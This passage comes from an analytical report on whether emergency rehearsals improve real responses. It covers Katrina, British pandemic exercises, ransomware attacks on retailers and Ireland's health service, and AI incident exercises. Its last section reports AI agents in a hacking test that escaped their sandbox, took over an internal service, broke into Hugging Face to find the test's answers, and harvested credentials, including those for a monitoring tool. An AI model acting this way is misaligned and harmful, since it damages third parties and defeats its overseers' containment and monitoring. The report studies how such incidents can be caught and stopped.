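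Progress then slowed. Organisers postponed a session planned for September 2004 because FEMA couldn't find $15,000 for travel, about 1% of what it eventually committed to the project. The session on transport finally took place in late July 2005. New Orleans had reserved buses for an evacuation, but its emergency chief told the group that the city lacked qualified drivers. The participants wanted 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in position 50 hours before a hurricane arrived, while one FEMA official suggested the evacuation would need 5,000 a day. The contractor delivered a draft transport plan on 27 August, two days before Katrina struck.

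The table compares the state of the planning with what happened.

| Problem | Planning by late August 2005 | During Katrina |
|---|---|---|
| Getting people out of the floodwater | The draft described how crews would take them to dry ground | Crews rescued thousands of people |
| Treating them outside hospitals | The draft described temporary medical sites, and a workshop refined the idea days before the storm | Rescuers took people to two of the three planned sites |
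| Moving them on by bus | Participants called it "less than 10% done" | Many people waited for days without food or water |
| Evacuating flooded hospitals | Planners had found no solution | Floodwater trapped patients |

The response went better where the planning was further along. This is stronger evidence than a survey. It also avoids a weakness of the insurers' figures, because much the same agencies dealt with all four problems, so the general quality of their management can't easily explain why some went better than others. But the planners may have made the most progress on the easiest problems. Finding hundreds of buses and drivers while a city evacuated would have been hard even with a finished plan.

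Many of the people who praised Pam had worked on it. Madhu Beriwal, who ran the contractor, told the Senate that the exercise had saved lives, and FEMA's former director of response said that the federal and local agencies would have done worse without it. The night manager of the federal coordination centre gave more convincing evidence in an email the night before the storm, when she had no reason yet to defend anyone. She wrote that her shift had searched the Pam plan and found tasks for federal agencies that nobody had dealt with, so the plan was useful as a checklist even as a draft.

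The exercise also left out evacuation before the storm. FEMA thought the original proposal, which covered 14 topics, was too expensive, so state officials cut six. Evacuation was one of them because other studies and plans already covered it. But FEMA had known since 2002 that about 100,000 people in the area had no transport. Most people with cars got out before Katrina, and the failure to evacuate everyone else led to preventable deaths. If the 2004 exercise had included evacuation, the city might have admitted its shortage of drivers a year earlier.

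The Senate committee concluded that Pam had improved the response and would have improved it far more if the agencies had finished the work sooner. Its main report, *Hurricane Katrina*, credits officials who used the drafts on their own initiative and criticises the neglect of many of the exercise's warnings.

### Alice, Cygnus and Covid-19

Britain held two relevant exercises in 2016, four years before Covid-19. Exercise Alice, in February, was about MERS, a coronavirus that had caused an outbreak in South Korea the year before. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) describes a discussion similar to those of 2020, in which participants asked how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people, whether isolation should be voluntary, and whether hotels could house people who had to isolate.

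Exercise Alice produced 12 actions. The Department of Health was supposed to assign each one to someone but never did. Its senior civil servant, Sir Christopher Wormald, told the inquiry that the department had partially carried out some of them. It never wrote a briefing paper on South Korea's response or completed a plan comparing quarantine with self-isolation. It had also paused a separate project on quarantine in East Asia to free staff for other work.

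In September 2020, the department concluded that understanding the Asian response sooner might have helped it start building testing systems earlier. This admission is fairly credible because the department was criticising itself. A lack of money can explain why Britain had no mass testing system in 2019, but hardly why nobody wrote the briefing paper, which would have cost very little.

Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, was much larger, with more than 950 people taking part over three days. The scenario was set in the seventh week of a flu pandemic that would cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The exercise produced 22 detailed lessons and the conclusion that Britain's plans and capability were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

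Nobody referred to this conclusion when a committee of ministers discussed pandemic flu in February 2017. The committee agreed to consider whether people without essential jobs should stay at home, and to look at more radical ways of controlling transmission. Officials then set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to carry out the work, but the board's plan left out both ideas. The committee never met again. The board didn't meet for a year from November 2018, partly because officials were preparing for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal.

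By January 2020, the board had completed a draft pandemic bill and some work on managing large numbers of deaths. It had not finished planning how hospitals and social care would take extra patients, and it had not revised the 2011 national pandemic strategy.

The follow-up to Cygnus may even have done some harm. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that hearing about the exercise and the board had reassured him that "everything was in hand". Without the board, he might have asked who was fixing the problems. The inquiry found that exercises and their reports had become an end in themselves.

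### Did Britain rehearse for the wrong disease?

The inquiry's timeline shows 13 key British exercises between 2003 and 2018, and five of them were about SARS or MERS, which are both coronaviruses. The common claim that Britain prepared for flu and got a coronavirus is therefore only partly true of its exercises.

None of the exercises combined a new disease with an outbreak on the scale of a pandemic. Alice dealt with a coronavirus, but in a limited outbreak. Cygnus dealt with a pandemic, but it was about flu and began in the seventh week, so participants could not practise stopping the spread. According to the inquiry, nobody at the health department or Public Health England looked at the two exercises together and asked how Britain might halt a new disease that could cause a pandemic. As a result, nobody rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory distancing or a lockdown.

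The national strategy helps explain the gap. It was based on the assumption that half the population would fall ill and up to 2.5% of those people would die, or about 837,500 deaths in 2020 (67 million × 0.5 × 0.025). It was mostly a plan for coping with these deaths and included little on preventing them. An exercise based on a plan tends to inherit the plan's assumptions, so it can reveal a shortage of hospital beds without prompting participants to ask whether so many people need to fall ill. Similarly, if an AI company begins every scenario with a confirmed escape, its staff will never practise deciding whether one has happened.

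The inquiry calls for a "red team" of outside experts to challenge the planning of each exercise, and for exercises to involve more of the people who would carry out a real response. Only eight of the 42 local resilience forums, which bring together local public services, took part in Cygnus. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, didn't hear of Alice until 2022. Its chief executive said that knowing about the possible role of quarantine would have changed local planning.

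The inquiry concluded that Britain would have been "far better prepared" for Covid-19 if it had held better exercises and properly acted on their lessons. This seems right, but we can't tell how many deaths better preparation would have prevented. South Korea was detecting cases and isolating contagious people in January 2020, which suggests that the measures discussed at Alice were worth having. But South Korea had built its laboratory network and spare hospital capacity after a real MERS outbreak, so its experience doesn't show whether an exercise would have persuaded a government to pay for them.

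### Exercise Pegasus

Britain ran another pandemic exercise, Exercise Pegasus, in the autumn of 2025. According to the ministerial statement *Pandemic Preparedness* (UK Parliament, 2025), it was the largest pandemic simulation in the country's history and involved every government department. Its three main days, 18 September, 9 October and 30 October, each covered a different phase of a pandemic.

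The scenario involved an enterovirus, from the same family as polio. According to the UK government's *Introduction and principles (UK wide)* (2026), officials deliberately chose a scenario unlike previous pandemics. Participants also tested a draft plan for respiratory pandemics, which the government intends to adapt for diseases that spread in other ways, such as through insects or contaminated food. These choices address part of the inquiry's criticism.

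The UK government (2026) released some early findings in March with its new pandemic strategy, and the full findings are due by winter 2026. The exercise showed that decision-making roles, frameworks and guidance needed to be clearer, particularly for local organisations. The government had developed a new document defining roles in central government the same year, so either the document hadn't solved the problem or the confusion was mostly outside central government. In the strategy, the government promises further guidance on who is responsible for what.

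A minister told the House of Lords in January 2026 that a final phase of Pegasus, on recovery, would follow that summer (Hansard, 2026). We therefore know from Pegasus what participants found and what the government promised to change, but it will be unclear whether the changes work until the government repeats the test or another pandemic arrives.

### Crimson Contagion

The United States received a similar warning but had far less time to act on it. From January to August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises simulating a flu pandemic that began in China. In the scenario, 110 million Americans were expected to fall ill and 586,000 to die. According to a draft report from October 2019, described in Pulse Uganda's *Before virus outbreak a cascade of warnings went unheeded*, federal agencies had argued over who was in charge,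 and state officials and hospitals had struggled to find out what equipment was available.

HuffPost, citing a *New York Times* investigation, reports that the Trump administration did little about many of the exercise's lessons. But HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) is dated January 2020, when Covid-19 was already spreading. Its first three groups of findings concern legal powers, funding and planning. Within a few weeks, the administration could have told states what was in the stockpile, but it could not have rewritten laws or secured a new budget. The exercise is good evidence that rehearsal can find problems that matter in a real emergency, but weaker evidence about whether governments fix them.

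### Countries that rehearsed together

Countries that rehearsed for flu before the 2009 pandemic gave a more favourable account. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness in Asia, the Middle East, and Africa* (Dausey and Moore, 2014) describes 12 tabletop exercises held between August 2006 and December 2008 with 558 participants from 14 countries. Three of the exercises brought together neighbouring countries in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and East Africa. According to the paper, countries that took part in these joint exercises reported that they had improved their response in 2009.

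This rests on the countries' own judgement, which Dausey and Moore take from two earlier publications. They interviewed some health officials themselves in January 2013, but asked how their countries had followed up the exercises and whether they still held them. The officials had also helped plan the original exercises, so they were unlikely to judge them harshly.

The claim is still plausible. Officials who have spent two days working with their counterparts across the border know whom to call when a traveller falls ill, and the East African exercise took place only a few months before the pandemic. But the researchers chose these countries because they already belonged to regional networks for sharing information about disease, and those networks could have improved the response without any exercises. A stronger study would test whether countries in the same network warned each other about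 their first cases sooner if they had rehearsed together.

The participants' ratings also cast some doubt on how well exercises expose faults. In five exercises where the researchers asked, between 50% and 77% of participants agreed that the session had identified important gaps, while at least 88% planned to use what they had learned. Dausey and Moore suggest that a discussion may not reveal practical problems, and that some participants may have felt uncomfortable pointing out weaknesses in their own government's system.

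### The same problems again

Some problems recur across exercises. The American health departments in RAND's tabletops didn't know who should lead, and neither did officials in Mongolia's bird flu exercise, the federal agencies in Crimson Contagion or, to some extent, the participants in Pegasus. These were different organisations in different countries, so the recurrence doesn't necessarily mean that anyone failed to learn. The right leader also depends on the emergency, so a government that has decided who leads the response to flu may have to decide again for a disease spread by insects.

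It is more worrying when the same country finds the same problem twice. A Welsh exercise in 2014 showed that adult social care would struggle to cope with a pandemic. In 2016, Cygnus showed how much hospitals would depend on social care if they moved patients into care facilities. Planning for this was still unfinished in England, Scotland and Northern Ireland when Covid-19 arrived. Protective equipment also came up in several exercises. Wormald told the inquiry that the country never ran out nationally during the pandemic but did have local shortages.

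Other problems recur because exercises keep missing them. Two experts on health inequality examined documents from 12 British exercises for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry and found no mention of the particular needs of vulnerable people. A list of recurring lessons would not have included this problem, because the exercises had not identified it.

The inquiry found that Scotland had not completed eight of the 22 recommendations from Cygnus when the pandemic struck. The unfinished ones included expanding social care, checking that protective masks fitted the staff who would wear them, and updating both the 2011 strategy and the pandemic guidance. Scotland had therefore completed 64% of the recommendations after three years' work, but a completion rate can overstate progress. It gives equal weight to revising a contact list and adding care beds, and organisations will naturally do the easier task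 first.

Officials left work from the exercises undone for several reasons. Nobody was responsible for the actions from Alice. A shortage of money delayed the follow-up sessions to Pam, and the British health department put too few staff on the follow-up work from Cygnus. More urgent work also took people away, first on homeland security after the attacks of September 2001 and later on a possible no-deal Brexit. Officials in Wales seem to have waited to act until the UK board updated the national strategy, which it never did.

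Moving staff to Brexit planning was not obviously foolish, because Brexit had a deadline. But there will always be other work with a deadline, so preparation for rare emergencies will keep losing staff unless somebody senior protects it. This is why the inquiry wants ministers to oversee the follow-up more actively.

### How far to trust the inquiries

The evidence from Katrina and Covid-19 comes mainly from inquiries into failure, which give a distorted picture of how often exercises work. Suppose floods hit 200 similar cities, half of which have rehearsed. The response fails badly in 40 of the unrehearsed cities and 20 of the rehearsed ones, so rehearsal has halved the number of failures. Governments hold inquiries into all 60 failures. In each of the 20 rehearsed cities that failed, investigators find an old exercise report with a warning that nobody acted on, and conclude that the exercise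 achieved nothing. Nobody investigates the 80 rehearsed cities that coped, although 20 of them would have failed without the exercise.

Hindsight also makes these exercises harder to judge. Alice and Cygnus together produced 34 actions and lessons, and other exercises added more. An official reading them in 2017 could not have known that quarantine would matter so much. If a severe flu pandemic had arrived in 2020, the board's work on managing deaths might have looked far-sighted, and few people would have asked about a missing paper on South Korea.

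Some of the criticism doesn't depend on hindsight. Whatever emergency came next, it was a mistake to leave the actions from Alice unassigned and to let a board responsible for urgent work go a year without meeting. A month before the storm, the planners had already written that transport planning for New Orleans was less than 10% complete.

The favourable evidence has the opposite bias. The countries that praised their flu exercises, the contractor that praised Pam and the hospital staff who praised the training they did before the Manchester bombing had all taken part in what they were judging. We can't assume the two biases cancel out, because we don't know how large either is.

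In its *Inquiry Recommendations*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry asks the four governments of the UK to publish a report on every civil emergency exercise, unless national security prevents it. Researchers could then list the problems found in exercises before an emergency showed which ones mattered, and check afterwards whether the response went better where governments had fixed them.

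## Cyber exercises and the attacks that followed

Cyber attacks are much more common than hurricanes or pandemics, and many of the victims hold exercises. That should make the attacks easier to learn from, but companies can keep them secret, and those that admit to one don't usually describe how they had prepared. In July 2025 Archie Norman, the chairman of Marks and Spencer (M&S), told MPs he understood that two large British companies had suffered major attacks in the previous four months without reporting them.

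We do know something about the preparation for three attacks. M&S and the Co-op, both British retailers, had rehearsed before criminals broke into their networks in April 2025. Ireland's health service had done no contingency planning for a cyber attack before one hit it in May 2021. All three attacks involved ransomware, which scrambles a victim's files so that criminals can demand money to unlock them. The Co-op blocked the ransomware before it could run.

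### Two retailers that had rehearsed

Executives from both companies described the attacks to MPs in the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). Both attacks began with impersonation. At the Co-op, someone posing as an employee answered security questions and got the employee's account reset. M&S's recovery dates come from its *Half Year Results For The 26 Weeks Ended 27 September 2025* (2025).

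| | M&S | Co-op |
|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal | Simulations and mock attacks the year before | War game for the leadership, and mock attacks by hired hackers |
| Attackers got in | 17 April | 25 April |
| Company noticed | 19 April | 25 April, within minutes of the first suspicious activity |
| First response | Crisis team met at 10 pm that night | Staff locked accounts, then cut off remote access on 27 April |
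| Public announcement | 22 April | 2 May |
| Recovery | Home delivery resumed in June, click and collect in August | Service restored after about two weeks |

Rob Elsey, who runs the Co-op's technology, told the MPs that the leadership team had war-gamed "this precise scenario", so everyone knew who would take which role. He said this "definitely paid dividends". Norman, however, told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that M&S's simulations were "as nothing" compared with the real attack.

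Both men could be right, because an exercise can settle who does what without preparing anyone for weeks on three hours' sleep a night, as Norman described his technical staff's life. Both also had a motive for their accounts, since the Co-op wanted to look well prepared and it suited M&S to suggest that no preparation would have been enough. Elsey didn't name a decision that went better because of the war game, so his evidence is weaker than that of the Manchester hospital staff, who could describe what they had done differently.

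Rehearsal probably doesn't explain why the Co-op recovered so much faster, because both companies had rehearsed. The Co-op's exercises may have been better, but the executives said too little about them for us to compare. A simpler explanation is that the Co-op caught the attackers about an hour after they took over the account, whereas at M&S they had two days. Another is that the Co-op had divided its network into zones, so the attack didn't reach its online business or payment systems. M&S's mixture of old and new systems was harder to divide. The Co-op may also have been more alert, since its executives had seen reports of the disruption at M&S, though they hadn't yet learned how the attackers worked.

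Both companies shut down systems themselves, and exercises could plausibly have helped them make that decision. On 1 May, six days after the break-in, the Co-op found software inside its network trying to contact the attackers' website. Its defences were blocking known addresses, but the software was making 4,000 attempts a minute and Elsey couldn't be sure of catching every one. The Co-op therefore cut off all communication in that part of the network, which disrupted its food ordering and several other businesses. Directors can agree in advance who may order a shutdown like this and how much lost business they will accept. Dominic Kendal-Ward, the Co-op's general counsel, said the most valuable preparation had been on making decisions under pressure, because nobody knows beforehand which systems an attack will hit.

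The shutdown forced the Co-op's warehouses back to manual processes, which made them much less efficient. When an MP asked whether the paper systems had been ready, Kendal-Ward replied that they were there, "but it is about how often you test them". A day of working on paper in one warehouse would probably have taught the company more about this than another war game in the boardroom. Nick Folland, M&S's general counsel, advised other companies to make sure they could run on pen and paper. Elsey thought relying on paper was no longer realistic and wanted a separate computer system in reserve for the most important tasks.

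### A health service that had not planned for it

The Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health services, had planned mainly for bad weather, pandemics, serious accidents and terrorism, according to *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review that its board commissioned from PwC. These emergencies fill hospitals with patients, and the planners assumed that the computers would keep working.

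On 18 March 2021, an HSE employee opened an infected spreadsheet attached to an email. The attackers then spent eight weeks in the network. On 10 May, a hospital noticed malicious activity on one of its servers. Another hospital passed on alerts to the HSE's IT office on 12 May, and the next day the HSE's antivirus supplier emailed its security team about threats that nobody had dealt with. The HSE didn't open an investigation after any of these warnings. The attackers set off the ransomware at one in the morning on 14 May.

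The HSE responded by shutting down all its IT systems. It lost email and its networked phones, so staff used mobile phones and fax machines or met in person. The technical teams couldn't start with the most urgent repairs because the HSE had no list of which clinical systems to restore first. Managers set up a war room in another organisation's offices on the second day, and a larger response centre a week after the attack. According to The Stack, a technology news site, 31 of the country's 54 acute hospitals cancelled services such as surgery and radiotherapy.

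PwC thinks the HSE managed the crisis better because of what it had learned from Covid-19 and from earlier computer failures. Running a real emergency for a year gives more practice than any exercise could, but Covid had never required managers to contact 130,000 staff without email.

The HSE finished restoring its servers on 21 September, 130 days after the attack. The attackers had released the key to unlock the files after six days, for reasons PwC doesn't give. Without the key, recovery would probably have taken far longer, and the HSE would probably have lost data because it copied its backups to offline tape only periodically. The possible benefit of rehearsal looks small by comparison. If an exercise had produced a list of priorities and a way to communicate, and these had saved a week, the recovery would have been about 5% shorter. That week would still have mattered a great deal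 to patients whose radiotherapy had stopped.

### Which delays rehearsal could have shortened

The last column of this table is a judgement.

| Delay | Likely cause | Could rehearsal have shortened it? |
|---|---|---|
| HSE didn't investigate the warnings | Weak monitoring and too few skilled staff | Possibly |
| HSE didn't know what to restore first | No list of priorities | Yes |
| HSE took four months to restore its servers | Widespread encryption and a frail, undivided network | Slightly |
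| M&S took two days to notice the attackers | The executives didn't explain this | Unclear |
| M&S took months to restore its online services | Old, interconnected systems | Slightly |
| Co-op warehouses were slow on paper | Too little practice, to judge by Kendal-Ward's answer | Yes |
| Co-op took two weeks to restore service | About 40 key pieces of equipment to rebuild | Slightly |

Rehearsal could have done least to shorten most of the longest delays. M&S and the HSE needed newer systems and better-divided networks, and the HSE also needed better backups. An exercise might have persuaded their boards to pay for these sooner, but the HSE's board had already heard about its IT risks several times, and the work would still have taken years. Norman said M&S had started with four-fifths of its computing on its own servers and an old mainframe it had to replace.

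The HSE's missed warnings are the most interesting case because acting on them might have prevented the disaster. On 13 May, the day before the ransomware went off, one hospital and the Department of Health stopped attacks on their own networks. A cheap drill, in which a hospital reports something suspicious and the HSE has to decide what to do, might have shown that such reports did not lead to action. But the HSE would still have needed people to investigate the reports. It had only about 15 people in cybersecurity roles, two of them students, and PwC found that they lacked the expertise for the job.

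Acting on a warning does not always stop an attack either. The British Library's *Learning lessons from the cyber-attack* (2024) describes an alert early on 26 October 2023. The security manager investigated it within hours and extended a block on the suspicious activity. Colleagues then examined the logs, found nothing obviously malicious, and unblocked the account involved after resetting its password. Two days later the Library discovered that ransomware had encrypted or destroyed many of its servers.

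The Library's crisis team was meeting over WhatsApp within two and a half hours of the first sign of trouble that morning. That would be a good result for an organisation that had rehearsed, but the review doesn't mention any exercise before the attack, so we can't tell from this case whether rehearsal helped. The case does include another weakness that people had found and not fixed. According to *Statement on British Library's 2023 ransomware attack* (2025) by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, the attack escalated because an administrator account lacked multi-factor authentication. The Library had identified gaps of this kind as a risk in 2020, so it would have learned nothing new from an exercise that exposed them.

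### Exercises among other causes

Research on the response to cyber incidents covers many factors besides exercises. *SoK* (Biege, Brockhoff and colleagues, 2026) sorted the findings of 105 studies by the factors that seemed to help or hinder an organisation's response. Exercises don't have their own category. In each of the two lists below, the percentages are shares of all the times the reviewers assigned a study to a category in that list.

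| Factors to do with people | Share | Factors to do with their surroundings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skills | 32% | Management, including staffing and workload | 19% |
| Awareness of threats and of what is happening | 23% | Tools, data and infrastructure | 16% |
| Collaboration | 19% | Procedures and policies | 16% |

These percentages show what researchers have studied, so a factor could be important even if few people have written about it. Biege and colleagues also warn that they have not shown that any factor causes a better or worse response. We therefore can't use the review to decide whether a company should spend extra money on an exercise or on another analyst.

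The review does suggest where exercises could help and where they would need other support. An exercise can teach people a procedure or introduce them to colleagues in another department, but it can't supply a missing monitoring tool. In one of the studies, a senior analyst said his manager was reluctant to give the team privileged access to systems because of liability concerns. A tabletop would quickly reveal that the analysts couldn't carry out their plan without that access, but the manager would still have to agree to grant it.

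Other studies found that managers judged analysts by how many incidents they closed. Analysts judged this way have little reason to spend a day finding out why the same incident keeps happening. The same pressure could easily keep them from carrying out the corrective actions from an exercise, since fixing a fault takes time and doesn't close any incidents.

The executives who spoke to MPs put great weight on stress and on making decisions under pressure, but researchers have studied these much less. Biege and colleagues list 29 papers on the effects of knowledge and skills, but only eight on decision-making and three on how people handle stress. The last figure is low partly because they classified each finding by its cause, so a study that found a small budget led to burnout counted under budgets. It is therefore still mostly a matter of opinion whether a calm tabletop exercise prepares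 people for a real attack.

### What cyber attacks add to the health evidence

Attackers, unlike hurricanes, respond to what the defenders do. The Co-op spent its first weekend locking the intruders out and had begun its forensic analysis by Monday, but that Thursday it found their software active in its network. A team that has only practised emergencies with one beginning and one end may relax too early.

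In a tabletop, the organisers write the attacks in advance. *The Concept of Cyber Defence Exercises (CDX)* (Seker, 2019), however, describes "full live" cyber exercises in which the attacking team changes its methods as the defenders improve. A NATO-affiliated centre in Estonia runs one of the largest cyber exercises, Locked Shields, every year. In 2017 it involved more than 900 experts, national teams from 20 countries and over 2,500 attacks on a simulated network.

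In the exercises Seker describes, defending teams lose points when an attack succeeds. They also have to keep services running for players who act like careless employees and open malicious emails. Defenders may not cut these users off, so a team can't win by shutting everything down.

Even these exercises are easier than a real attack in some ways. The attackers use weaknesses that the organisers have planted, and they are not allowed to touch the systems that run the exercise. Seker, who worked at the NATO-affiliated centre, lists observers' notes and participants' questionnaires among the ways to evaluate such exercises. Cyber Europe, a civilian exercise that the EU's cybersecurity agency holds every two years, brought together 30 countries in 2016. Exercises on that scale may help countries cooperate, but a questionnaire at the end has the same limits as in a pandemic exercise.

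Attackers can also disable the tools that responders need. In Manchester, people struggled to reach the Force Duty Officer by phone even though the bomber hadn't attacked the phone system. The HSE lost its email and networked phones along with its patient records. PwC advises organisations to test their plans against the loss of every IT platform, security tool and usual means of communication, with a recovery that lasts weeks or months. Most exercises could include a simple version in which the facilitator announces after ten minutes that the company chat has stopped working and asks everyone to find each other another way. The same inject would suit an AI company whose agents can read or write to its chat system, because staff might not want to discuss there how they plan to stop the agents.

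Dependence on suppliers can expose a company to attack and slow its recovery. Norman said the attackers got into M&S partly through another company. M&S temporarily removed its suppliers' access to its systems and at first allowed people to work on them only from inside a protected data centre. He acknowledged that this was slower than having contractors around the world do the work. M&S later told shareholders that the attack affected trading and the availability of goods until the end of its financial year, though the effect diminished over time.

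A company can prepare for some of these problems on its own. The Co-op had signed a contract with forensic investigators before the attack, so it could call them in that weekend. Other problems only show up in an exercise if suppliers and customers take part. The Co-op supplies independent co-operative societies, and the disruption in its depots affected their shops even though nobody had attacked them. If a supplier is absent, staff can only guess how quickly it will answer the phone and what it will agree to switch off. An AI company running an exercise without its cloud provider would have to guess the same things.

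## AI exercises so far and the AI-agent incidents of 2026

Companies and governments have held exercises about AI since at least 2024, but few of the published scenarios involve agents acting outside their instructions, as agents did in the summer of 2026. The best-documented case is the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The accounts from Hugging Face and OpenAI show who noticed what, who could have stopped the agents, and when outsiders found out.

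### What the exercises have covered

In 2024, CISA held two tabletop exercises with companies, US agencies and foreign partners. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the exercises aimed to explore how to share information about cyber incidents involving AI systems, examine how companies respond when such an incident has several stages, and find weaknesses in their plans. In the second exercise, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tested a draft playbook for handling AI security incidents together. CISA published the scenarios and said it would use the lessons in the playbook.

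A tabletop is a good way to test a draft on the people who will use it. Manchester's hospitals also rehearsed a draft plan, and they used it eight weeks later. But a cyber incident involving an AI system is not necessarily a control incident. If a criminal has tampered with a power company's AI software, the staff have to find an intruder, whereas in a control incident they have to decide whether to halt agents that they started themselves and that may be working as intended.

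In-Q-Tel (IQT), which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, has also developed tabletops on AI failures. In one scenario, a data scientist discovers bias in a deepfake detection tool after analysts have used it to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences (IQT, 2026). The scenario tests whether an organisation can withdraw a conclusion it has already relied on, which is a different skill from stopping an agent. IQT also wrote a guidebook in 2024 to connect ordinary cybersecurity response with the response to AI failures.

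*Test your scenario* (2026), from Australia's National AI Centre, contains three exercises for ordinary businesses. In one, a chatbot misleads customers; in another, a recruitment tool may be treating applicants unfairly; and in the third, a grant application written with AI contains inaccurate citations. Three to five people spend an hour on a scenario, half of it on injects, and finish by agreeing on one to three actions they could realistically make progress on within a few months.

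An AI company could copy one of the guide's techniques. When someone says "We would check the policy", the facilitator asks which policy, who owns it and where it is recorded. This needs no extra resources and can turn a vague answer into a finding. The National AI Centre also advises facilitators to steer the group away from how the AI works. That suits a shop with a misleading chatbot, but a company whose agents have escaped can't decide what to switch off without discussing how the agents work. The sessions are for "learning, not assessment", so they aren't meant to produce scores.

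In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) consider more extreme cases, in which people fail to constrain an autonomous AI and the consequences could be catastrophic. They argue that comprehensive emergency protocols could reduce the risk. Control incidents can be far less serious, and the minor ones are more useful for practice because a company can learn from repeated minor escapes whether its protocol works, without waiting for a catastrophe.

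AI companies have disclosed very little. In October 2026, Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would happen after a catastrophic AI event, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. According to *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), the planning includes worst-case scenarios but focuses mainly on educating members of Congress so that the companies can influence the laws that follow. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company's teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios". Anthropic declined to comment.

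A company can reasonably plan for the politics of a disaster, but a team could rehearse its dealings with Congress many times without learning whether its on-call engineer can stop a run. Curi doesn't report whether OpenAI's exercises also cover stopping a run.

None of these organisers appears to have published how quickly or how well participants performed, or whether they later fixed the problems they found. These exercises therefore add little evidence on whether rehearsal works.

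### The break-in at Hugging Face

In June and July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents have to find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the limits of its models' abilities. The agents were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, but some got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers.

The table is based mainly on OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The detail about Hugging Face cutting off the agents comes from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

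| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and OpenAI's responders traced the activity to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After a crash, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and restarted the tests on 7 July |
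| By 13 July | Hugging Face detected an intruder | Its security team cut off the intruder's network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face still did not know who was responsible | It announced the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI learned of the announcement | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems | Responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |
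| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | It contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies made the connection |
| 21 July | | OpenAI told the public |

Before Hugging Face cut them off, the agents had run code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. According to noze, the attack involved about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, but most of the work happened in one day. A company that takes a day to respond to agents like these may act only after most of the attack is over.

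Between 13 and 19 July, Hugging Face could only shut the agents out of its own network. OpenAI could have stopped them altogether, but it did not know that its agents were responsible for the break-in. The agents remained active at OpenAI and gained extensive access to its systems on 19 July.

OpenAI had a chance to make the connection two days earlier. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack run entirely by a system of AI agents. OpenAI had been running agents trained to break into computer systems, and had found less than two weeks earlier that some had taken over an internal service. But when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it was worried about being a victim. Asking "Could these be our agents?" might have prevented the second attack. The connection is easier to see in hindsight, since a criminal could also have built such a system from freely available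 models.

OpenAI's list of key events includes no alert between the crash in early July and 19 July, although the agents attacked Hugging Face during that time. OpenAI acted decisively when agents crashed one of its internal services and again when they broke into its infrastructure, but its account mentions no alarm triggered by the harm to Hugging Face.

Recognising the incident was the slow part of the response. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day. An exercise that begins after everyone knows the agents have escaped, like the companies' planning for the political aftermath, would therefore have practised the fastest part.

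### Could rehearsal have changed the response?

The most important decision came on 27 June, almost two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, when the on-call staff advised against stopping the run. The responders already knew that the suspicious activity came from ExploitGym and that the agents were using an internal service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network.

A drill on the halt command wouldn't have helped, because nobody decided to use it. The staff had to judge whether the agents had gone too far. That is harder in a hacking test than in most settings, because the agents are supposed to behave like hackers and an alert about hacking doesn't prove that anything is wrong. In a tabletop beforehand, the people running the test and the people on call could have agreed on what would count as too far. For example, they might have decided that agents could attack anything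 inside the sandbox, but that any attempt to use another internal system would end the run.

An exercise might also have shown that warnings weren't reaching the right people. A team had noticed the message board in May, and responders identified it again on 27 June. But OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July its significance was still "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". In Manchester, too, people knew about a weakness before the disaster, but the organisation did not act on it. A facilitator could test for this by giving one piece of information to the research team and another to the security team, and seeing whether anyone combines them.

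Rehearsal would have done less to prevent OpenAI's mistake when it restarted the tests. Its engineers had blocked the routes they knew about. The rebuilt service came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and agents reached the internet through it by another route at 00:06 on 8 July. The engineers needed to attack the rebuilt service, or have someone else attack it, before letting the agents back in. An exercise could have reminded managers to ask for such a test, but a discussion would not have found the route the agents used.

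The delay on 19 July is the one a drill could most plausibly have shortened. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, the agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and created a new administrator account. OpenAI's timeline doesn't show how long responders spent reaching people, investigating the alert and deciding what to do, so it is unclear what a drill should have covered.

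That alert arrived at about 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July also came at weekends. This may be a coincidence, and the people on call may have been in another time zone. But agents run at weekends, so a company that tests its response only on weekday afternoons will not learn how well it responds at other times.

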